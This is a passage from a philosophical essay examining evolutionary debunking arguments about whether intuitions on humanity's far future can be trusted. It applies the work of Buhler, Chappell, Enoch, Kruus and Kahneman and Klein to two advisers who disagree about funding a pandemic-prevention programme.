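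The writer Brian Tomasik suggests treating the considerations people know about as a sample of those they don't. Almost every consideration people can think of counts against starting fights with strangers on the street, so the ones nobody has thought of probably do too. Buhler answers that the sample may be biased, because people who already dislike street fights may be better at finding reasons against them. That seems a weak reason to ignore such a lopsided sample, but the dispute hardly matters for the pandemic programme. Ines and Paul can each produce a long list of serious considerations, so Tomasik's method wouldn't clearly favour either of them.

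Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Buhler dismisses the idea that good judgment about the far future is a by-product of other traits, saying this would be a lucky coincidence. That dismissal is too quick, since physicists understand quantum mechanics even though natural selection never favored people for understanding it. But physicists also test their hunches and drop those that fail. Judgment calls concern what general reasoning cannot settle, and nobody can test Ines's hunch about the year 5000. The by-product objection therefore helps her less than the example of physics suggests.

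Buhler offers three explanations for why people might have strong intuitions about the far future even if those intuitions don't track the truth. A disposition that worked in one environment may mislead people in another, the intuitions may be an accident of evolution, or selection may have favoured hopeful beliefs because they made people keener to survive and have children.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

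Accepting Buhler's second premise may itself take a judgment call. If evolution never selected for good judgment about such things, the argument would undermine its own support. Buhler replies that accepting the premise takes only basic logic and some understanding of evolution. Ancestors who couldn't reason at a basic level died, but nobody died from misjudging an action's total effects over all future time.

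This reply addresses the biology but not the philosophical principle that connects it to the conclusion. Buhler assumes that people shouldn't rely on a belief unless they have reason to think its source does better than chance. It isn't obvious that selection favoured ancestors who got this principle right.

In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) defends debunkers against a similar charge. Koon objects, among other things, that the charge implies that no evidence of a general impairment in someone's reasoning about what they ought to do or believe could ever undermine their moral beliefs. That seems wrong, because someone who learns that a drug has damaged their judgment should trust it less, even though they need some judgment to see this. Some norms about evidence probably evolved because they are true, which also helps Buhler's case. If falling temperatures weren't a reason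 to expect bad weather, people who treated them as one would often have wasted effort storing food.

### What the commenters found missing

The first commenter, Michael St. Jules, pointed out that Buhler's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, at least not without further premises, though Buhler had expected everyone to agree that it does.

One gap in the argument is that something other than evolution could have corrected people's judgment. Buhler accepted this and gave God as an example, but ordinary learning is a more likely one. Experienced radiologists can spot a tumour at a glance, although humans didn't evolve to read X-rays. They learn to do it by finding out later which patients were ill.

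The same gap appears in Buhler's exchange with a commenter called OscarD, who asked about forecasts of the 2024 American presidential election. Well-informed people disagreed about that too, partly because of hunches they couldn't explain. Buhler answered that some election forecasters have a good track record, presumably because people with a good sense of social and political currents survived better. But we know from their record that these forecasters are reliable, whatever the reason, and regular practice with known results seems to explain their success at least as well as natural selection does.

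So the argument needs a third premise, that neither learning nor anything else has corrected our judgments about the far future. Adding this premise makes the argument stronger. It is almost certainly true, because nobody has ever made a judgment about the next five thousand years and found out whether it was right.

The other gap St. Jules pointed out is harder to fill. Perhaps a belief doesn't need a reliable source, or any evidence of one, to be justified. According to a view called phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to someone, that alone gives them some justification for believing it, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Buhler admitted that he had been assuming otherwise, and edited the post to say that it relied on some unstated premises. Phenomenal conservatism would give Ines some initial justification for her optimism. But it would also give Paul some for believing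 the opposite, which seems true to him, and each of them would then have to decide what to make of the other's impression.

OscarD also doubted that the lack of a reliable source should lead to agnosticism. In OscarD's view, if one person is 53 per cent confident that a project would be good for the far future and another is 45 per cent confident, each can act on their own figure. Buhler said he would trust neither figure more than the guess of "a dart-throwing chimp". He thought the case for agnosticism depended on the second premise. OscarD had called that premise "pretty solid" and thought the case depended instead on whether a rational person always needs a precise probability.

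### Optimism and the value of having children

Buhler's later post, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues specifically against people like Ines. In its account, her judgment calls might come from a process that makes them reliable, such as selection for correct beliefs about the long term, or from one that makes them unreliable, such as selection for pro-natalist beliefs, which favour having more people. People who felt that humanity had a great future might have had more children, or fought harder to stay alive, whether or not they were right. If that explains why Ines is optimistic, her optimism isn't evidence that the future will be great.

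Buhler calls this argument valid but not necessarily strong, because its strength depends on how plausible the unreliable source is compared with the reliable one. He compares optimism about humanity only with its rivals, pessimism and agnosticism, and doesn't claim that it is easier to debunk than, say, favouring one's own family. Nor does he claim to have shown that optimism is unwarranted. He doubts that the argument will persuade many optimists, and thinks it might work better to show them an important consideration they had missed, so that they start to wonder what else they are missing.

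Cody Fenwick, who wrote the most detailed reply to the evolutionary claim, thinks such stories are too easy to invent. For example, pessimism might have been useful because it alerted people to dangers, and agnosticism because thinking about the distant future takes effort and rarely helps anyone find food. Fenwick doesn't believe these stories either, and thinks selection more plausibly favoured people who wanted sex and cared for their children than people with particular views on population ethics. Fenwick considers a belief suspect only when research in evolutionary psychology shows that evolution best explains it, which would require evidence that the belief is heritable and that selection favoured it.

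Fenwick was right to reject Buhler's claim that it is "trivially true" that selection has favoured optimism to some extent. Buhler's reason was that some optimists had more children than other people because of their optimism, but optimism wouldn't spread by natural selection unless optimists' children were more likely than other children to be optimists. Fenwick also argued that the neutrality intuition is too common for selection to have pushed people strongly towards pro-natalism. This argument is weaker, because most of the Americans surveyed by Caviola and colleagues thought it was good to add a happy person to the world.

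Buhler's better reply was that people can reason their way out of a belief even when evolution pushed them towards it, so the existence of former optimists proves little. He also insisted that Fenwick was answering the wrong question. Many people have no view about what would be good for the far future, but most of those who do think preventing extinction would be good, and Buhler wants to know why they believe this rather than the opposite.

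The exchange ended on 27 March 2025, when Buhler asked whether they disagreed that evolution could directly influence longtermists' beliefs only if selection had favoured concern for the long-term future. Fenwick didn't answer. It seems clear that evolution could influence those beliefs without such selection. A person who loves children because of kin selection may feel that a world without children would be dreadful, and may rely on that feeling when arguing about the year 5000. An evolutionary influence on Ines is therefore quite plausible, but the causal premise requires that the influence be strong enough to explain her view, and this reasoning doesn't show that it is.

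### How much evidence does a debunker need?

Philosophers have had the same argument about debunking in general. Isserow, in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, observes that debunkers traditionally rely on a "how-possibly" story, an account of how our moral faculties might have evolved. Kahane thinks it doesn't matter whether a particular story is true as long as some story of that kind is. He adds that a moral disposition produced by chance rather than adaptation would be even more like the toss of a coin.

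Arnon Levy and Yair Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, reply that debunkers haven't shown that any such story is true. They raise several problems for the idea that natural selection produced the content of people's moral beliefs:

- Moral views can change too fast. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and the rights of gay people have changed greatly within centuries or even decades, which is hardly any time for biological evolution.
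- Moral views differ too much between societies. Nearly every society forbids some kinds of harm, but societies disagree about whom one may harm and when. In economic games played in many different societies, people's ideas of a fair offer also varied substantially.
- The models of kin selection and reciprocity explain how animals behave, not what people believe.

Levy and Levy also suspect that Street chose examples that suit her argument. Her list includes the belief that people have special obligations to their children, which fits evolutionary theory well. It leaves out widespread beliefs that seem to bring no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that racism is deplorable or that people should protect the interests of future generations. Street can answer that culture and reflection sometimes lead people away from their basic tendencies. But Levy and Levy think she hasn't shown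 that selection produced those tendencies, and until someone does, they regard debunking arguments as little more than a promise of evidence to come.

Appealing to cultural evolution instead may not help the debunker's argument. Levy and Levy point out that social learning has helped people discover a great deal in science and mathematics, so a belief that spread by learning may have spread partly because it was true. This is a fair point about subjects where people can check their answers, but it has less force for beliefs about the distant future, where learners cannot tell a teacher's mistakes from insights.

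Kahane is right that Ines can't restore her credibility merely by showing that her intuition isn't an adaptation. Levy and Levy are also right that a possible bias isn't the same as an actual one, and their objection seriously weakens Buhler's argument about optimism, because that argument depends on a specific claim about births for which he offers no data.

If people's concern for future generations comes from recent moral reflection, Buhler can't use natural selection to discredit it. Nor can someone who wants to trust Ines because of evolution use the five-step argument to support it. Buhler's general argument is unaffected, because it doesn't require selection to have produced anyone's beliefs about the far future.

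### Judging the claim on its merits

Chappell's more fundamental objection would apply even if biologists proved that optimism was an adaptation. To find out where they disagreed, Buhler asked him to imagine that Alice believes in pro-natalism entirely because that belief helped her ancestors to reproduce, so she could be right only by luck. Buhler then asked whether learning this wouldn't discredit her belief.

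Chappell replied that philosophical truths don't cause anything. The wrongness of cruelty can't act on someone's brain the way a tree in front of them can. Every philosophical belief therefore has a causal explanation that doesn't involve its truth. If that were enough to discredit Alice's belief, it would discredit every other philosophical belief too, including Buhler's belief that origins matter. Good reasoning can't exempt a belief from this problem, since people reason from premises and can't have reached their first premises by reasoning.

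Chappell applies this even to an example that Derek Parfit thought decisive. A hypnotist tosses a coin and, because of how it lands, makes people believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Parfit held that if we discovered we got the belief this way, we couldn't justifiably assume it was true. Chappell agrees, but says we couldn't justifiably assume it before we heard about the hypnotist either. In both cases we should examine the belief in light of everything else we think, and keep it if it still seems right.

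This goes too far if people ever have to rely on their first impressions. Suppose a judge feels sure that one of two evenly matched violinists played better, then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people prefer whoever plays second. If she can't listen again, she should stop relying on the feeling, because she no longer has any reason to trust it. Chappell could answer that philosophers can always re-examine their impressions by thinking more. But in Buhler's case, Ines and Paul have already thought about everything they can and have only their impressions left to rely on.

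Much of the dispute depends on what people may assume when they check whether the source of a belief is reliable. Chappell thinks that nobody can tell which philosophical dispositions are reliable without first deciding which philosophical beliefs are true, so an optimist may answer that evolution led people to a correct belief about the value of human survival. Koon argues for an independence requirement, which rules this answer out. People who learn that a drug has impaired their mathematical reasoning shouldn't use their mathematical intuitions to judge whether that reasoning is reliable, just as an astrologer shouldn't use astrology to judge whether her horoscopes are reliable.

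Both positions have problems. If Ines may assume that survival is good when she checks her intuition that survival is good, the intuition will always pass, and so will Paul's if he assumes the opposite. If nobody may assume anything about value, even the belief that agony is bad will fail, and it is hard to see how anyone could give up that belief. It seems reasonable to be stricter about judgments that intelligent, informed people dispute than about those that nearly everyone would keep however long they reflected. That standard leaves Ines's verdict on the next five thousand years open to challenge, but not the belief that agony is bad.

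Chappell's point also doesn't cover the factual part of Ines's verdict. When she gives little weight to the futures with tyrannies and miserable animals, she is making a prediction as well as a moral judgment. Perhaps moral truths can't cause beliefs, but facts about farming, technology and political power can, and people make better or worse predictions about them. The origin of a factual belief matters, as it would if a hypnotist had made an engineer believe that a bridge was safe. So it is fair to ask whether a process that produces predictions like Ines's has ever produced accurate ones.

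Chappell has a strong intuition on his side. He thinks it is plain good sense that everyone dying would be bad, and that overturning this would take far more than a debunking argument. A commenter called JoA objected that Chappell's wording makes his position look more obvious than it is, because longtermists are mainly concerned with whether it would be bad if no more people came to exist, and it is easier to be unsure about that. Chappell answered that if everyone died, there would also be no future people. That is true, but the surveys about extinction suggest that most people's horror at the sentence "everyone dies" is at least partly horror at the deaths.

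Towards the end of their exchange, Buhler asked Chappell what two people should do when they have considered every argument and still disagree. Chappell thought they would probably have nothing left to discuss. Buhler asked whether it would then be arbitrary for him to prefer his own starting points to Chappell's. Chappell said no, because a person can have a good reason that other people can't recognise as one. Each side may reasonably keep its view, though perhaps only one really has good reason to, and which one is partly a matter of luck. Buhler said he was glad they had found the crux.

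Chappell may be right about what Ines is entitled to believe. But a government deciding whether to spend 300 billion dollars gets little help from two advisers who each claim to have a good reason that the other can't see.

### Why this doesn't help Paul

Paul might welcome Buhler's arguments, but he can't use them to support his own view. Buhler acknowledges this and explains that he attacked optimism because it is more popular. Kahane likewise notes that people can sometimes debunk both sides of a dispute.

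Here they probably can. Buhler's general argument applies directly to Paul, since he also weighs happiness against agony and guesses at considerations that nobody has thought of, and nothing has ever corrected his guesses. Evolution might also explain his pessimism. If selection made people quick to expect harm because false alarms did little damage, it could have made the tyrannies and the suffering seem more likely to Paul than they are. There is no more evidence for this story than for the one about optimists having more children, so Ines shouldn't make much of it. But Paul can't dismiss the story about his pessimism for lack of evidence and still rely on the one about her optimism.

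Only the third adviser, who declined to take either side, would be following Buhler's advice. Suspending judgment means giving the question no probability, rather than treating a good future and a bad one as equally likely. The third adviser therefore has no probability to use in calculating whether the programme is worth its price.

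## Is what helps survival also what is good?

The third adviser could do the sum if there were a general reason to think that whatever helps people survive is good. That claim is step 3 of the argument for trusting Ines, and it is close to the premise of a well-known reply to Street by the philosopher David Enoch, who defends the realism she attacks. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks her challenge is strongest as a demand that realists explain why people's beliefs about value match moral truths that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. He answers that selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, and that survival is good.

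### The third-factor reply

Two things can match because a third thing produced both. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, gives an example. You decide to stay at home ill tomorrow and tell a friend, who believes you, and the next day you stay at home. Your intention explains both your friend's belief and your absence. The belief didn't keep you at home, and your absence couldn't have caused a belief your friend formed the day before.

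In Enoch's reply, survival is the third factor that connects beliefs with moral truths:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Ancestors who felt that they ought to do things that helped their families survive left more descendants than those who didn't.
3. People today therefore tend to believe that they ought to do such things.
4. Because survival is good, there really is some reason to do them.
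5. Many of these beliefs are therefore true, although nobody's ancestors had to detect a moral truth.

For example, mothers who believed they ought to feed their babies had more surviving children because feeding keeps babies alive. On Enoch's view, the fact that feeding keeps babies alive also explains why mothers ought to do it. The first explanation is causal, but the second is about what makes an action right, so moral truths don't need to affect anyone's brain.

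Robert Nozick suggested something similar in 1981, and several philosophers have since developed their own versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by David Copp, in which moral truths are about the rules that let a society meet its basic needs, such as surviving and staying at peace. Evolved moral beliefs would probably fit such truths fairly well. But Copp's version makes a society's survival good almost by definition, and a society's needs don't obviously include those of the pigs it farms.

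### Does the reply assume what it should prove?

"Survival is good" is a moral belief, and one that evolution would have encouraged whether or not it was true. Street can therefore ask her original question again about Enoch's premise. She also calls third-factor replies like Enoch's "trivially question-begging", and compares them to a worthless defence of eyesight: "I see a table, and there is a table, so the eyes that evolution gave me are reliable." A better defence is that animals that couldn't detect solid objects walked into them or got eaten, so selection improved eyesight. Biologists had to use their eyes to learn this too, but it does explain why accurate eyes would be more useful than inaccurate ones.

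Berker answers that Street's own view has the same problem. Street holds, roughly, that if someone judges that they have a reason to do something, and this doesn't conflict with their deeper judgments, then they do have that reason. This is also a claim about what gives people reasons, so we can ask where it came from too. More generally, nobody can justify trusting their most basic faculties without using them, so a rule against using them this way would discredit perception and logic along with ethics.

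But some doubts deserve a better answer than others. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) contrasts a sceptic who merely points out that all your senses might be deceiving you with an optometrist whose tests suggest that you can't tell blue from green. It may be fair to dismiss the sceptic, but it would be silly to answer the optometrist by pointing at a wall and insisting that it is green. Vavova thinks evolutionary debunkers should offer evidence that people are probably mistaken, as the optometrist does, because demanding proof without any assumptions would leave nobody with any knowledge.

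In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk says the key question is whether realists are entitled to Enoch's premise. They seem to be entitled to it in the case of a baby's survival, which hardly anyone doubts is good, but the value of humanity's next five thousand years is disputed. Nobody has shown that Ines is wrong about it, so her intuition hasn't been shown to be unreliable. But someone whose moral judgment seems as good as hers disagrees with her, and she can't settle the matter by consulting the same intuition again.

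### Good for whom?

Paul can fully accept Enoch's premise and still oppose the programme, because other things can outweigh survival even if it is "at least somewhat good". When one New Guinea clan destroyed another, surviving was good for the winners, and so were the loyalty and courage that helped them win. Anyone judging the whole outcome would also have to count the losers. Judging humanity's survival in the same way means counting the animals that people affect and the people who will have terrible lives.

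In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler lists fifteen things that bear on the answer, the last being how to weigh the others. Much of the disagreement is about five of them. The best survey of the evidence is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

- **People.** Most people say they are content and report more pleasant emotions than unpleasant ones. The average could still be bad if the worst suffering is intense enough.
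- **Farmed animals.** There are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every person, and most farmed animals live on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect factory farming to end or become kinder, but meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years.
- **Wild animals.** There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person. Many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost at once. Settlers could spread such lives to other planets, while cities and farms on Earth reduce their number.
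- **Digital minds.** Nobody knows whether a computer program could have feelings. If it could, people might run vast numbers of such programs as tools, and their welfare could matter more than everything else put together.
- **Successors.** If humanity died out, another species might build a civilisation, or aliens or an artificial intelligence that people had made might settle this part of the universe.

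Whether the future is good overall can depend on a seemingly technical choice about how to weight animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that projects today's world into space. The future came out good when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. An animal with one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for 1/10,000 of a person under the first rule and 1/100 under the second, so the second gives small wild animals much more influence. Evolved feelings about survival don't indicate which rule is right.

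### The strongest case that survival is good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore rely on a better argument, about what people want, instead of that projection. Future people will probably have far more power to get what they want, and they will probably want things that we would either value after careful reflection or not care about. Very few will want exactly what we would consider terrible. Some people are sadists, but many more wish others well. If even a small share of a rich civilisation's resources went to making others happy, and a much smaller share to making them miserable, the good could be far greater than the harm.

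This argument doesn't require future people to be exceptionally good, and it gives some support to Ines's hope that concern for others will keep spreading. Its weak point is unintended harm. Factory farmers want cheap meat and have no wish to hurt chickens, but the chickens suffer anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such side effects could outweigh the good that people do on purpose. They think this probably won't happen, because with the same resources, minds designed to be happy could contain much more happiness than neglected minds would contain misery.

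They also argue that pessimists should worry about who would replace us, since other civilisations would probably share fewer of our values. That is true, but the pessimist also has to weigh how likely a replacement is and how bad it would be. If the chance of a replacement is *p* and it would be *x* times as bad as a bad human future, humanity's survival is the lesser evil only if *p* × *x* is more than 1. If the chance is one in ten, the replacement has to be more than ten times as bad.

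Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent extinction are good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. The exception is views focused mainly on preventing suffering, on which the value of these efforts could be close to zero.

### The strongest case from suffering

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described two worlds. In the first, everyone is very happy and nobody suffers. In the second, an even larger number of people do nothing but suffer, and an enormous number have lives barely worth living. Anyone who thinks enough mild happiness can make up for any amount of agony has to prefer the second world if it has enough of these barely worthwhile lives. Many people find this unacceptable, and some conclude no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

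On that view, a long future is probably bad even if nearly everyone in it is happy. With trillions of people there would almost certainly be some torture, and the happiness of the rest wouldn't compensate for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about what people want doesn't help much here, because it shows at most that there would be more happiness than suffering.

The view also has a serious drawback, since it implies that a world with a billion flourishing people and one tortured child is worse than an empty one. Few people seem to believe this. On average, the Americans surveyed by Caviola and colleagues would call a world good even if a minority of its people were in agony.

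Paul doesn't need such an extreme view, though. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world that contains only intense, mindless pleasure, which is good but not very good, with one that contains only intense pain, which is terrible. A very good future might need knowledge, friendship, freedom and much else together, while pain alone is enough to make a future terrible. If so, there are more ways for the future to go badly than to go well, and someone who cares about happiness as well as suffering can be a pessimist.

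A cautious decision-maker might also prefer extinction to a long future while agreeing with Ines about the odds. Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers decision rules that give extra weight to worse outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of −100. The expected value of survival is +20. One cautious rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain over it multiplied by the square of its probability. This gives survival a value of −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28, so extinction is better under this rule.

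Few people who put suffering first draw the conclusion in Pettigrew's title. The post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues for spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives, and explicitly rejects raising the risk of extinction.

### How confident does an optimist have to be?

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) asks how valuable preventing extinction is when we are unsure whether the future will be good. He notes that expert forecasts of politics and economics are little better than chance five years ahead, and that some demographers won't forecast population beyond about thirty years. He argues that we plausibly know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad in many thousands of years.

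If so, Kruus gives a good future and a bad one a 50 per cent chance each, and the expected value of the long future is zero. The only value in preventing extinction is then in saving the people the disaster would kill.

A little optimism can change this completely if the future is big enough. If a future with *N* lives will be either entirely good, with probability *p*, or entirely bad, its expected value is:

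***pN* − (1 − *p*)*N* = (2*p* − 1)*N***

Kruus considered futures that mix good and bad lives, and estimated how probable a good future has to be for the expected value to reach 10¹⁴ good lives. That figure is the lowest Greaves and MacAskill use to defend longtermism.

| People who will ever live in the future | Probability of a good future needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁵⁸ | 50.0000000000001% |
| 10²⁴ | 50.00000001% |
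| 10¹⁸ | 50.01% |
| 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| 30 billion | No probability is high enough |

So an optimist who expects 10²⁴ people needs hardly any confidence to reach the conclusion, while one who expects birth rates to stay low and only 30 billion more people to be born can't reach it however confident they are. The first case should make people uneasy, because an enormous conclusion would depend on whether someone's probability was 50 per cent or 50.00000001 per cent, and no intuition is that precise.

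Kruus then turns to a proposal much like the one that Ines and Paul are considering. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending 250 billion dollars on health systems around the world, assuming this would cut the risk of extinction from a biological disaster this century by 1 per cent of its current level. They divided the cost by *N* × *L* × *R*, where *N* is the expected number of such disasters in the century, *L* is the years of life that one would destroy and *R* is the 1 per cent reduction. They took *L* to be 10¹⁶, or ten billion people living for a million years. Depending on *N*, saving a year of life would cost between about 13 cents and 1,600 dollars. Five of their six estimates were below 100 dollars, which is roughly what the best global health charities spend to save a year of life.

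If the long future has an expected value of zero, *L* falls to 4 × 10¹¹, or fifty years for each of the eight billion people alive now. That makes each year of life 25,000 times as expensive. Kruus reports costs of between 32 and 395,000 dollars, but his calculation leaves out *R*. Including it raises the costs about a hundredfold, to between about 3,100 and 39 million dollars, and the programme is then less cost-effective than the health charities on every estimate.

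The same slip matters more for Kruus's most encouraging result, that a 50.1 per cent chance of a good future is enough for the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. With *R* included, the chance has to be about 66 per cent if the future will be entirely good or entirely bad, and about 81 per cent if every mixture of good and bad lives is possible, as in his model. If an intuition raised Ines's confidence from 50 to 57 per cent, the programme would beat the charities on only two of the six estimates, those with the highest probabilities of extinction by disease, even assuming the future will be entirely good or entirely bad.

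These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method makes prevention look too cheap. If he is right, an optimist would need to be even more confident. The figure of 50 per cent is also doubtful. Kruus defends it by saying that for every utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. But Ines and Paul have different reasons, about the spread of concern and the growth of farming, and these don't mirror each other, just as Greaves's arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation didn't. The third adviser, who refuses to give any probability, would say that the expected value is unknown, not zero.

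### Can survivors correct our mistakes?

Ines might try to avoid the question. If nobody knows whether the future will be good, we could keep humanity going and let better-informed people decide later whether to continue, since extinction can't be reversed. This option-value argument rests on the three assumptions Buhler identified.

The first assumption is that later people will be more confident than we are about whether humanity should continue. This is plausible where the answer depends on facts. By the year 3000, people may know whether insects suffer and what life on other planets is like. It is less plausible where the answer depends on values, since philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years without agreeing on how much happiness makes up for agony. People can also become more confident without learning anything, as dictators often do.

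The second assumption, that later people will be right, requires them to have better values as well as more knowledge. The historical record is mixed. People abolished slavery in most of the world, but they later built factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that each generation tends to regard its own values as obviously correct, so later people might be sure their values were better than ours when they were only different. Selection could also make values worse by favouring the settlers who worry least about the harm they do.

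The third assumption is that surviving would do more good if it turns out to be right than harm if it turns out to be wrong. This is the least secure assumption, because to limit the harm, people who knew the right answer would still have to act on it against their own interests and get everyone else to do the same. If a single group insisted on settling other planets, the restraint of the rest would achieve little. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that once settlements are far apart, they may be unable to coordinate at all.

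A civilisation thoughtful enough to give up its own expansion for moral reasons would probably have expanded fairly decently anyway, while a cruel or indifferent one wouldn't consider stopping. Suppose a good future is worth +100, a bad one −100, and the two are equally likely. If people in bad futures always stopped before doing any harm, the expected value of survival would rise from 0 to 50. If they stopped in only one bad future out of ten, it would rise to 5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz support preventing extinction, but they think the option to stop is worth little. In their model, the future's value has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option adds 0.07.

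However, that figure covers only the choice not to settle space. Survivors can also correct mistakes without giving up on the future, as they did when they abolished slavery. They could close factory farms or give legal protection to digital minds. This version of the argument is better and counts in Ines's favour, although no later reform helps those who have already suffered.

Whether survival is good still depends on who is in charge. One commenter on the option-value post observed that the argument works best when the options being kept open are your own, and that humanity as a whole may choose quite differently from you. Another pointed out that survival keeps bad options open too. Humanity might use another thousand years to end factory farming, or to set up a permanent tyranny.

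## Do old intuitions carry over to unprecedented choices?

Even if an attachment to survival usually led our ancestors to good choices, it might not do so now. Step 4 of the argument for trusting Ines is that today's choices are enough like past ones for the old dispositions to still work. Nobody has ever decided whether to pay 300 billion dollars for a slightly better chance that there will be people in the year 5000. But some hunches about unfamiliar situations are very good, and psychologists who study professionals have a fairly clear idea of when that happens.

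### When an expert's hunch is reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions went right. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they began to write together. But Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed on two conditions that an intuition has to meet before it counts as skilled:

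1. The situation must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably go with what happens next.
2. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found real cues, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' hunches were good because infections have early signs and because they had seen many babies fall ill.

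A trader's feeling about a share fails the first condition, because if the public could see a sign that the price was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed it up. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

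Feeling sure of an intuition does not make it reliable when the conditions are not met. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure.

Ines clearly fails the second condition. The year 5000 is nearly 3,000 years away, so learning from a hundred such judgments, one after another, would take her about 300,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed. She may still be excellent at judging how diseases spread. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and that neither they nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much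 worse at spotting fraud. A government that relies on Ines about influenza could easily rely on her too much about the distant future.

The first condition is harder to assess, because some things about the distant future are regular, such as the orbits of the planets. But Kahneman and Klein think large-scale history is too complex to forecast. They imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say in what ways.

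Natural selection can make up for a lack of personal practice only when a danger recurs and its consequences affect which traits are passed on. A defender of Ines could argue that selection has done this for her, since someone who has never met a snake may still be quick to fear one, and personal experience can't explain that. But snakes bit people in every generation, whereas human extinction has been neither a regular danger nor a source of consequences that selection could act on, so the argument doesn't extend to the far future.

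The government could not easily replace both advisers with a formula, because someone would have to build it from similar cases with measurable results, and there are no other human futures to measure. Where such cases exist, formulas often do better than people. In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine, the rules did better in about half and the humans in only eight.

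These conditions apply most directly to the factual part of Ines's judgment, such as her prediction that people will stop treating farm animals cruelly, and less easily to her moral views. Nobody learned that agony is bad by making predictions and checking them, so if we trusted only practised judgments, we would have to reject that belief too.

### Evolutionary mismatch

People like sugar because sweet foods were scarce and nourishing for their ancestors. This taste now helps make many people ill. Biologists call this a mismatch, meaning that people now live in different conditions from those in which the disposition evolved.

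In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that much of our moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where a person could harm only a few others at once. People therefore care most about the near future and those close to them, and they respond weakly to large numbers of victims. Persson and Savulescu consider these limitations extremely dangerous in a world with nuclear weapons, engineered germs and a warming climate. They propose improving people's moral dispositions, with drugs or other biomedical methods if safe ones can be found.

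This is awkward for the five-step argument. Persson and Savulescu would probably sympathise with Ines's programme, because they want people to worry more about threats to humanity's existence. But they see evolved intuitions as the obstacle. If they are right, people have to cultivate Ines's concern for the year 5000 against their inherited tendencies, and she can't also claim that those tendencies support it.

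However, anyone can describe a disposition they dislike as a mismatch between evolved psychology and modern life. In 1979 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the demand for a just distribution of wealth is left over from life in small hunting bands and threatens the market economy. A socialist could just as easily say that greed is the leftover and threatens the welfare state. Neither argument shows which disposition we should give up. Persson and Savulescu likewise have to look at present-day dangers to decide which tendencies are harmful, and their account of the distant past adds little to that decision.

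The account is also disputed. Researchers disagree about how much early human groups fought one another, and people show curiosity and generosity towards strangers as well as hostility. Buchanan and Powell, who accept much of the view that early humans were warlike, think evolved moral tendencies respond to their surroundings, so people can extend their concern more widely when life is safe and prosperous. Tendencies that adapt in this way may suit new conditions better than a fixed one, such as the taste for sugar.

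So a mismatch removes a reason for trusting an old intuition, namely that it worked before, but doesn't prove the intuition wrong. That is still a serious problem for step 4, because the argument includes no other reason to trust the intuition.

### Automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, such as the horror most people feel at the thought of pushing someone in front of a trolley. They are efficient and usually good enough. The manual mode is slow, conscious reasoning, which takes effort but can handle unfamiliar situations.

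Greene points out that an automatic reaction works well only if experience has tuned it. Genes can carry the results of our ancestors' trial and error, a culture can pass on what earlier members learned, and individuals can learn from their own mistakes. A problem is unfamiliar, in his sense, if none of these has given us adequate experience of it. Our instincts about such a problem are extremely unlikely to be reliably good, so Greene thinks we should rely less on them and more on reasoning.

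This is a better argument than an appeal to evolution alone, because it allows for what people learn after birth. Whether humanity should last another five thousand years is an extremely unfamiliar question by Greene's standard. He also treats moral disagreement as a possible sign that a problem is unfamiliar, since at least one side's automatic settings must be going wrong. The disagreement between Ines and Paul may be such a sign.

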